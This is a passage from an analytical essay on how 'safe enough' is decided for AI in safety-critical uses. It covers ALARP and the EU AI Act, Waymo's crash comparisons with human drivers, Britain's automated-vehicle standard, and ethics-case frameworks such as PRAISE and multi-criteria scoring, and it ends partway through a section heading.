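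Under this rule, the cost of a second blood-pressure sensor would not be a reason to leave it out. A European annex to the 2012 edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, explicitly drew this contrast with ALARP. The rule is stricter on paper, but it doesn't account for the fact that patients can't benefit from a device their hospital can't afford.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also seek "an appropriate balance" in implementing measures to meet the Act's requirements in areas such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

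The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk and has no equivalent of the disproportion factor. "Technically feasible" seems to exclude cost as an excuse, but a provider could argue that "appropriate balance" permits it. The more natural reading is that the balance is among protective measures, which can interfere with each other, as when a system's explanation is so long that its human supervisor reacts too late. Under either reading, two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same second sensor and both claim to have followed Article 9, whereas under ALARP they would at least have to argue about the same ratio.

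The original text of the Act applied Article 9 from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the Act's current text may differ. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval rules. Lawmakers are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when they next revise those rules.

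### Trading one risk for another

Adelard applies ALARP to learned components in its study of AI for ONR. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. A nuclear operator may still be able to justify using one if the remaining risk is tolerable, because AI may remove a larger risk than it introduces.

Sending a robot into a radioactive area, for example, spares a worker the dose. But if the robot breaks down and people have to retrieve it, they could receive more radiation than the robot saved. AI might also detect a fault in the plant earlier than conventional software would, which puts less stress on the other protection systems, but unnecessary shutdowns may cancel this gain. Adelard thinks an AI system with only marginal benefits, on only some inputs, is unlikely to pass, particularly if it also brings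 significant new hazards.

This kind of trade is one of three arguments that Adelard says an operator can make. Another is that nothing dangerous follows when the AI fails, for instance because a physical stop prevents a valve from opening too far. The third is that some other part of the system, or a human supervisor, will catch the failure. An operator can often make the last two arguments without knowing exactly how often the AI fails.

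Even if every possible output is safe, the operator still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe in that case. When the argument rests on trading one risk against another, Adelard refers operators to existing guidance and leaves the comparison for any particular plant outside the study's scope. That comparison is the hard part because it requires an estimate of the risk the AI adds.

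### When nobody knows the failure rate

The calculation for the robotaxi sensor assumed that the sensor would prevent exactly two deaths. A real company would have to know how often the existing detector misses a cyclist and how often the second sensor would miss the same cyclist. Testing may not establish either rate, because Bloomfield and Rushby argue that current tests of learned components give very low confidence.

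Suppose the engineers can say only that the sensor would prevent between half a death and eight deaths over five years. The cost is then between 20 and 1.25 times the benefit. At 20 times, the company could refuse to fit the sensor even with a factor of 10, but at 1.25 times it would have to fit it even with a factor of 2. HSE recommends varying the assumptions like this to see whether the result changes, and in this case it does.

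Defenders of ALARP can reply that it was never meant to depend on such calculations. HSE forbids companies to use a cost-benefit analysis as their only argument, or to use one to undermine existing standards. In most cases, inspectors ask whether a company has followed good practice, meaning precautions that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law. This is a good reply for an established technology such as scaffolding, but HSE concedes that there may be no relevant good practice for a new one, and the company then has to go back to comparing risk with sacrifice.

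A better reply is that the burden of proof is on the company. It has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and a range from 1.25 to 20 does not show that, so it has to fit the sensor. I find this persuasive for one sensor, but it is less clear how many sensors the argument would require. The benefits of a third and a fourth would be at least as uncertain, and HSE also tells its inspectors that ALARP does not require every possible precaution.

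Engineers usually deal with such gaps by making cautious assumptions, and ONR expects this in most situations. But it warns that caution can backfire. If an engineer assumes that the second sensor will usually miss whatever the first one misses, the second sensor looks nearly useless, and the company has grounds to leave it out. ONR therefore prefers best estimates for some decisions, such as those about severe accidents, along with checks for "cliff edges", where a slightly different assumption leads to a much worse outcome.

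Engineers can also try to produce the missing numbers. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose that a regulator set a maximum rate for each severity of harm and apply it to every type of traffic scenario. Some rules stay absolute, such as never causing a collision when everyone else behaves reasonably. If the regulator tolerates one serious injury per 10 million hours of driving in encounters with cyclists who emerge unexpectedly, and a car has one such encounter every 100 hours, then at most one encounter in 100,000 may cause a serious injury. To be 95% confident that the car meets this limit, the developer needs about 300,000 simulated encounters without a serious injury.

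That can be done on a computer, but the accuracy of the answer depends on how realistic the simulated cyclists are. The proposal also sets only the floor. Myers and Saigol exclude the search for further precautions, so a developer who passes their test still doesn't know whether the second sensor is worth fitting.

### The value of a prevented death

The £2 million in the example mostly reflects what people would pay to be a little safer, and nobody is billed for it. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. By comparison, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to the government of a fatal workplace accident at £140,900, in 2025 prices.

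Thomas (2019) argues that the British figure has lost credibility. His alternative, the J-value, is the cost of a precaution divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the extra life expectancy it brings. He would reject any precaution with a J-value above 1. Thomas calls the method fully objective, which seems too strong, since someone still has to decide that life expectancy is the right thing to count. HSE's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* also grew out of a concern about how robust the official value of a year of life is. Counting years instead of deaths would favour precautions that protect children over those that protect the elderly, and HSE knows of no agreed weights for such comparisons.

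The value placed on a prevented death can matter as much as the disproportion factor. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.2 million in 2023, or roughly £10 million. At that value, the robotaxi sensor's safety benefit would roughly equal its cost, so the company would have to fit it under almost any factor above 1. The discount rate matters too, at least for plants that run for decades. A death prevented 30 years from now counts for 36% of one prevented today at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5%, but for 64% at the 1.5% that HSE treats as the effective rate for safety benefits.

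The government's appraisal guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, defends money values on the grounds of consistency and transparency. Without them, one department may spend far more than another to prevent the same harm without anyone noticing. A company that turns down the sensor has decided not to spend £10 million per death prevented, even if it never names a value. The disproportion factor also gives some protection against a value that is too low. With a factor of 10, the company would have to fit the sensor even if the official value were only £1 million.

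## The view that a system is safe enough when it beats the human it replaces

A simpler test than ALARP, which weighs a precaution against its cost, is to compare the whole system with the people who do the job now. If automated cars caused 10% fewer deaths per mile and took over a quarter of US driving, they would prevent about 1,000 of the country's roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. On this view, a regulator who keeps such cars off the road until they meet a stricter limit accepts about 1,000 extra deaths for each year of delay.

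Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, similarly complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while putting up with human drivers' safety record.

Supporters often add that most crashes involve human error. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation paper, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. This supports their view less than it seems to, because a computer makes its own errors and cannot prevent all the errors of the people around it.

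### The RAND model of early and late deployment

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the US research organisation RAND, estimated what waiting would cost. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
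| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied how fast self-driving cars improve, how quickly people buy them, and how much people drive. Launching early saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

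Much of the gap between the two scenarios comes from the model's assumption that cars improve by driving on public roads. The early cars therefore become nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale. If developers could reach the same standard by 2035 with test fleets and simulation, waiting would delay sales by 15 years instead of 20. The delay would also cause relatively few extra deaths, because the early cars would still be rare in those years and only moderately safer than human drivers.

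The model is now mainly of historical interest. Nobody sold such cars to the public in 2020, and robotaxi fleets have stayed small. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, about as far as all U.S. drivers travel in 45 minutes. Their crash rates were already far below those of human drivers, which suggests that self-driving cars can improve a great deal before most people use them.

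Kalra thought the right safety threshold for selling self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She warned that if the cars went on sale as soon as they beat the average driver, a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would.

### Positive risk balance

Engineers call this comparative test positive risk balance. Its best-known version comes from the German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving, which concluded in its June 2017 report that authorities may license an automated system only if it is expected at least to cause less harm than human drivers.

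The commission treated this as a necessary condition and added others. The protection of individuals comes before utilitarian considerations. When an accident is unavoidable, the software must not choose victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex, or offset one victim against another. Developers may adopt general programming rules that reduce the number of injuries, but people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who had no part in creating it. A car with failed brakes therefore must not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to spare its passengers.

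Koopman and Widen complain that the car industry usually takes only the risk balance from the report. They also doubt that a fair human baseline is easy to establish.

Nolte and colleagues find that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both take human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. Suppose human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles on motorways and 3 per million on all roads together. An automated car that drives only on motorways and has 2 per million is safer than the average driver, but it has twice the injury crash rate of the motorway drivers it replaces.

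### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

The largest comparison so far comes from Waymo itself. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault and estimates how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
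|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Some of these counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals were calculated from the counts with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to account for chance in small numbers of events. They do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

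The human figures start from police crash records and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Several choices then affect the result:

- Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Judging a robotaxi fleet by the national number of crashes would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.
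- Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
- Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

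*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles.

The figure for serious injuries is the least certain. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi, even if its behaviour helped cause them. Police records also leave out vehicles that were not touched, so the human and robotaxi figures are consistent, but the omission could hide a harm that is more common with robotaxis than with human drivers.

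Another objection, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises about a separate study, is that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo replies persuasively that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell as much as injury crashes did.

That separate study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas and years. Allowing for chance variation in the crash count, the reduction is roughly 60% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)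 reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied a lot by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so their figures need not agree, but a single percentage hides these differences between cities and studies.

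Both studies find less improvement in rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Front-to-rear collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. It shows little about their safety on freeways or in snow, and nothing about other companies, most of which do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the US regulator. But a company can have an ordinary mix even if its cars crash twice as often as human drivers.

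### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to test whether its death rate differs from that of human drivers. The distance required grows with the number of deaths. If human drivers average one death per 74 million miles, a fleet with no deaths needs about 222 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. With one death it needs about 350 million, and with two about 470 million.

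A small improvement takes many more miles to demonstrate than a large one. A car that prevented four deaths in five would average one death per 370 million miles, so it could pass after driving around that far. A car that prevented one death in five would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of passing. The early cars in the RAND model, which are 10% safer, would need even more, so nobody could have used death counts to confirm that they met the threshold for going on sale.

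Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. The result is an average across past versions, weighted towards the recent ones that drove most of the miles.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because a car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will avoid starting many conflicts anyway. These simulations can show that the software would avoid the crashes humans have, but they leave out kinds of crash that only the software would have.

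### The careful and competent driver in British law

The average driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

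A car slightly safer than the average driver would improve road safety overall but might be less safe than a careful driver. Koopman and Widen raise the possibility that a car as safe as a careful driver would make travel more dangerous if its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is much safer than a car. By Waymo's own injury figures, its fleet reduces crashes as long as every 100 robotaxi miles replace at least 18 miles of human driving. If those miles replace only bus journeys, injuries rise even if traffic hardly grows. Waymo's reply that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit of its cars therefore uses the wrong threshold.

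The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft proposes an equivalent one. *Automated vehicles* explains that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way. A higher standard would also go beyond a planned UN regulation, which refers to a competent and careful driver, and might delay vehicles that would save lives. The last reason is the RAND argument applied to a stricter human benchmark.

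The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, drive predictably and respond safely to the emergency services. The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British deployments will be too small for some time to produce statistically reliable results, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle has been authorised. Ministers would therefore judge behaviour before authorisation, using simulation, track tests and road trials, and check the effect on safety each year afterwards.

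Britain's driving test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use to judge human drivers so that it also covers automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering holding these vehicles to the standard of a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is less certain for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches someone handle twenty junctions well can reasonably expect similar driving at the next one, but a learned component may fail on a scene that looks almost identical to one it handled correctly. The annual monitoring could reveal such a failure, but only after people had been exposed to it.

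Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, driving in comparable places. Waymo's crash comparison does not do this, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Still, a careful driver's rate of injury crashes would have to be less than a fifth of the average driver's to match Waymo's.

### When the total falls but one group loses

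Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical case in which total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year and automated cars then replace them:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The cars easily pass the test of positive risk balance, but Koopman and Widen expect some of the people affected to find the outcome unacceptable. They give a similar case in which fewer people die overall but more emergency workers die at the roadside.

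Someone who cares most about total deaths can answer that 50 fewer people die, and that pedestrians and passengers are largely the same people at different times of day. The risk of death halves for a person who walks and rides in average proportions. A person who did not know how they would travel would probably choose the automated cars.

But people know how they travel. In this example, the new cars increase the risk for anyone who faced more than about 47% of their earlier risk while walking. Children, and adults who cannot afford to ride in a robotaxi, are likely to be in that position. Their risk can double without their consent or any benefit to them.

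Another reply is to compare automated cars with human drivers separately for each group. The cars may then kill no more than 20 pedestrians and no more than 80 other people. They fail because they kill more than 20 pedestrians, so their maker has to change them, perhaps by slowing them down wherever people may step into the road. Suppose the new version kills 20 pedestrians and 40 other people. It passes, although it kills 60 people in total, ten more than the original version. If the maker could find no version that passed, human drivers would stay, and 50 more people would die than with the original automated cars.

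Separate limits are also harder to test. Pedestrians account for about 19% of US road deaths, so even a fleet that killed no pedestrians would need to drive nearly 1.2 billion miles to show that it was safer for them than human drivers. Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a car exactly matched human drivers for each of 20 groups, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group appeared worse off. Regulators would have to choose a few groups in advance, and any group they overlooked would have no protection.

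Injuries provide some evidence much sooner. Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93%, more than its injury crashes as a whole, so its record so far does not match Koopman and Widen's hypothetical. Another company's cars could still match it, particularly if their sensors were worse at detecting pedestrians.

The British draft sets a weaker version of the group limit. Vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft gives no figure for what counts as disproportionate. A doubling of pedestrian deaths presumably would, but an increase from 20 to 22 might not if total deaths halved.

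### Combining the comparison with other criteria

Waymo assesses each new version of its software before release, rather than treating its crash record as proof that the version is safe enough. The assessments cover the vehicle's hardware, its driving and the company's operations, and they feed into twelve release criteria. The comparison with a human benchmark is only one of these criteria. A separate review, through the safety case, examines whether the process is appropriate.

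Waymo also tests its software in potential collisions and compares it with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the danger. This model is much closer to Britain's careful and competent driver than the crash statistics are, and it requires no mileage figures for such drivers. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company monitors its cars after release to check whether they meet the measures on which it based its approval.

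An invented candidate illustrates how the criteria can work together. The human benchmarks in the first two rows are Waymo's, and the remaining figures are made up:

| Measure | Current version | Candidate | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.70 | 0.60 | Below 3.77 (human benchmark) |
| Pedestrian injury crashes per million miles | 0.03 | 0.05 | Below 0.34 (human benchmark) |
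| Simulated collisions avoided | 85% | 88% | At least 80% (attentive driver model) |
| Emergency vehicles blocked per million miles | 0.2 | 0.6 | At most 0.3 |

A company that looked only at total harm would release the candidate, while one that required a pass on every row would hold it back because it blocks too many emergency vehicles. Waymo's published criteria do not make clear whether Waymo would release it.

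The pedestrian row shows a weakness in the human benchmark, because the candidate increases pedestrian injury crashes by two thirds and still passes by a wide margin. As automated cars improve, the benchmark becomes too lenient to prevent such declines in safety. Waymo's overall injury crash rate could rise more than fivefold before it reached the human rate. The argument that delaying safer cars causes deaths also supports a stricter comparison, because once a safer automated car is available, replacing it with a worse one causes deaths too, even if the worse one beats human drivers.

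## The view that safety is one value among several

A robotaxi company might train its cars to spot hidden cyclists sooner if it kept a year of video from every street they drive along. Fewer cyclists would be hurt, but the company would also hold a record of who walks past whose front door. It cannot decide whether to keep the video from injury statistics alone. ALARP doesn't help much either, since it weighs a precaution against the operator's money, time and trouble, not against the privacy of passers-by.

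Habli and colleagues at the University of York want the people who write safety cases to deal with such questions openly. In their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), "balanced" means that developers should not achieve safety "unjustifiably" at the expense of other values, such as fairness, privacy and human autonomy. A company may therefore give up some of the public's privacy to make its cars safer, but it has to justify the loss to the people who bear it.

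The values don't always conflict. In intensive care, nurses normally need a written prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription afterwards. Software that blocked any infusion without a recorded prescription would enforce a sensible safety rule, but would also take away a freedom that patients sometimes depend on. Similarly, a human supervisor is a weak safeguard if the system leaves them no real power to overrule it.

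A robot that helps disabled people dress at home is a harder case. A remote support team monitors the robot, which helps keep its user safe. But the more the team can see, the less privacy the user has while partly undressed.

### The modules of an ethics case

The ethical part of BIG comes from an earlier template called PRAISE. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents this template using the example of a robotaxi service. PRAISE replaces a safety case's claim that the service is acceptably safe with the broader claim that it is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

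The template borrows four principles from medical ethics (do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, be just) and adds transparency in a supporting role. Each has its own module of the argument, and four of the five modules gather information:

- **Benefit.** The team lists every group that might gain from the service. For each benefit it records the kind, the likelihood and the importance to that group, and it plans how to check later that the benefit is still there. Passengers may get cheaper and easier journeys, residents cleaner air, and the council lower costs. The team needs evidence for these, because, in a line that Porter and colleagues quote from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".
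- **Harm.** The team does the same for hazards. Injury belongs here, and so do stress, the loss of privacy for pedestrians whom the cars film, and the loss of work for taxi drivers. A detector that works less well for some groups of pedestrians is also a hazard.
- **Autonomy.** The team checks that the service does not manipulate or deceive people, that they can consent to it or opt out, and that someone can stop a car that malfunctions. The car should also respond to considerations its users would endorse. A woman travelling alone at night, for instance, may not want it to pick up a drunken stag party. Where asking everyone is impractical, a trusted regulator may consent on their behalf.
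- **Transparency.** The team shows that people can get the information they need to check the other modules. The standard comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: the information should be true, relevant, clear and neither too much nor too little. If the cars keep failing to hand over to a human operator at certain places, an investigator should be able to find out how the developers chose the training data.

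Safety engineers have long experience of estimating how often and how badly people will be injured. Porter and colleagues concede that they have no comparable methods for psychological harm, loss of privacy or constraints on autonomy, and no agreed thresholds for how much of each is tolerable. A team can still record these harms as "unknown", which is better than omitting them, but it then has to weigh them against a measured injury rate.

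### The justice module and reflective equilibrium

The benefit, harm and autonomy modules each produce a table showing how the service affects each group. The justice module combines the three tables to support the claim that the distribution is fair to everyone affected.

The team first removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear risk without any benefit. If robotaxis do nothing for pedestrians, the company has to change the service or find another way to benefit them. A group that gains only a little needs compensation. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system if the team cannot remove such a combination.

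The team then checks whether the service would entrench inequalities. Passengers as a whole may benefit while disabled people cannot get into the cars or poorer residents have to travel further for a ride they can afford.

In the invented city discussed earlier, automated cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. A limit on the risk to pedestrians would rule those cars out, but PRAISE does not do so automatically. If pedestrians also get cleaner air, they receive a benefit as well as bearing risk, and the outcome depends on whether they could reasonably object to the arrangement as a whole. I think they obviously could, but they would have to persuade others in a meeting rather than show that the cars exceed a numerical limit.

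For the trade-offs that remain, Porter and colleagues propose reflective equilibrium, a method the American philosopher John Rawls used to work out principles of justice. A person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revises whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together. PRAISE turns this into a group procedure for specialists from several disciplines and the people affected (or representatives they trust). The group's judgements and principles must also fit the technical, financial and legal facts.

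With the robotaxi videos, it might go like this:

1. Residents judge that a year of footage from outside their homes is intolerable. Cyclists judge that it is intolerable for the company to throw away evidence that could save their lives.
2. The group looks for principles behind these judgements. One might be that nobody should be under constant observation without having agreed to it, and another that a company should learn from its near misses.
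3. The engineers report that the cars learn almost everything from the ten seconds around each near miss.
4. The group proposes that the company keep those ten seconds, blur the faces and delete everything else the same day.
5. If blurring turns out to make the footage less useful for detecting cyclists, the group goes round again.

The method is attractive when values have no common unit, because nobody has to decide how many hours of privacy equal one broken leg. It worked here, though, because it turned out in the third step that the cars did not need the whole year of footage. If they had needed it, the residents and the cyclists would still disagree.

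It is also unclear when the procedure is finished. Porter and colleagues say a group reaches equilibrium when nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise to endorse the result. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, say instead that the group reaches it when nobody is inclined to revise their judgements. Two people who stop revising their views but still disagree pass the second test and fail the first. Under the first test, anyone can also block a decision by finding every compromise unpalatable.

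Porter and colleagues worry about this, particularly when the person holding out is rich and powerful. They consider Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine not knowing what position they will have in society, but doubt that real participants could keep this up. They prefer the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that participants should look for terms that others with the same aim could not reject. They also recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on course. These precautions are sensible, but they give a lot of power to whoever judges which objections are reasonable.

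### Three fleets for a city

McDermid and colleagues apply the approach to a hypothetical city whose 50 diesel buses provide about 250,000 passenger-kilometres of travel a day. The council wants to replace them with self-driving electric vehicles, and its planners draw up three options. Fleet A has small cars with two or four seats. Fleet B has half as many small cars, plus some buses at busy times. Fleet C has shuttles for up to eight passengers.

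In the table below, plus and minus signs mark improvements and losses compared with the present buses. A double sign marks a large improvement or loss, and 0 means no real difference. "Disabled travellers" are holders of a blue badge, the British permit for people with mobility needs.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 two-seat and 250 four-seat cars | 125 of each, and 25 buses | 175 shuttles |
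| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per passenger-km | 45 g | 87 g | 46 g |
| **Availability of transport** | | | |
| Lone travellers | ++ | + | 0 |
| Large families | −− | − | + |
| Families with prams | − | − | + |
| Disabled travellers | −− | −− | 0 |
| Over-60s with free passes | ++ | ++ | + |
| **Employment** | | | |
| Bus drivers | −− | − | −− |
| Maintenance staff | ++ | + | + |
| **Autonomy** | | | |
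| Lone travellers | ++ | + | − |
| Large families | −− | − | + |
| Families with prams | −− | − | 0 |
| Disabled travellers | −− | − | − |
| Over-60s with free passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carbon figures cover the manufacture of the vehicles as well as their use. McDermid and colleagues assume 45 grams per passenger-kilometre for the small cars, 46 for the shuttles and 150 for the buses. (Their inputs for the two-seat car actually work out at 40 grams, which makes no difference to what follows.) In Fleet B, small cars provide 150,000 of the daily passenger-kilometres and buses the other 100,000, so the average is

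*(150,000 × 45 + 100,000 × 150) ÷ 250,000 = 87 grams.*

The planners apply thresholds before weighing anything. If the national government sets a limit of 50 grams per passenger-kilometre, Fleet B is ruled out. If the limit is 100 grams for the fleet as a whole, Fleet B is allowed, although its buses on their own would fail. The result also depends on a guess about how full the buses are. At an average of 20 passengers, the buses emit 150 grams per passenger-kilometre, but with 53 of their 60 places filled, Fleet B would just meet the stricter limit.

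Thresholds can apply to the other values too. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a council might find Fleet C unacceptable if lone travellers had no say over who shares a shuttle with them late at night. Together with the 50-gram limit, this would leave only Fleet A, so the council would choose it without weighing the values against each other, even though it is the worst of the three for large families. If the council also insisted that no group may end up much worse off than today, it would have to reject all three fleets, because each column contains at least one double minus.

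McDermid and colleagues assume that all three fleets remain options. None is best on every measure. Fleet C is the safest and suits families best, Fleet A is best for lone travellers, and Fleet B does the least harm to bus drivers. All three are Pareto-optimal, so the council cannot discard any of them without deciding whose losses matter more.

McDermid and colleagues suggest taking Fleet C, which does well on most measures, and repairing its faults. The council could retrain the bus drivers, let disabled people drive their own cars into the centre again, and add a few small cars for people who want to travel alone. I find this the most persuasive part of the example, because finding a better option usually helps more than finding a better way to choose between bad ones. But the small cars do less well in crash tests than the shuttles, so adding them gives up some safety for some autonomy.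 Someone still has to decide how many to add, and McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not show how a group would use reflective equilibrium to do so.

They would also need better information about safety. The council cannot work out from a rank of 1 or 2 how many injuries separate the two fleets, or how much safety it would be giving up. The ranks come from crash-test scores for each type of vehicle, and the buses score badly partly because of their mass. But a bus with 20 passengers replaces at least ten small cars, so far fewer vehicles pass each pedestrian. A ranking by injuries per passenger-kilometre might well put the buses higher.

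### Turning many values into one score

Engineers who want a more formal method than a stakeholder discussion can use multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once, usually by calculating an overall score. Confiance.ai, a French research programme whose participants include Thales, the car supplier Valeo and the national metrology laboratory, has adapted these methods for AI in safety-critical systems. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps.

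The first is to break "trustworthiness" down into a tree of attributes, with the overall judgement at the root and things that people can assess directly at the leaves. The main branches in 2023 were technology (which includes safety, accuracy and robustness), interaction with users, ethics, and outside bodies such as auditors. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a later review from the same programme by Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, has six branches, including data quality and human control. Explainability could go under either ethics or interaction, and Mattioli and colleagues say the programme's choice was arbitrary.

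The second step is to find a measure for each leaf. The measure for the completeness of a data set is the share of items that are not missing, so 950 usable records out of 1,000 give 0.95.

Most measures are not directly comparable and cannot simply be added up, so the third step converts each one to a scale from 0 (the property is entirely absent) to 1 (it is fully satisfied). The conversion is meant to represent how satisfied the stakeholders are with each level, so it contains value judgements of its own.

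The fourth step combines the scores. The usual method is a weighted sum, which has a well-known problem. Take two versions of the sepsis software from the first section, with invented scores:

| | Weight | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Performance | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Explainability | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.665 | 0.650 |

System X wins, although it is only half as safe on this scale and safety counts for as much as the other two criteria together. Its excellent performance and explanations compensate for its poor safety. A hospital that was unhappy with this could raise the weight of safety slightly, to 0.52, and reduce the other weights in proportion. System Y would then win, but a version of System X with slightly better performance would beat it.

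A minimum score solves the problem more directly. If a system must score at least 0.6 for safety to be acceptable, System X fails regardless of the weights or how good its explanations are.

### What a Choquet integral adds

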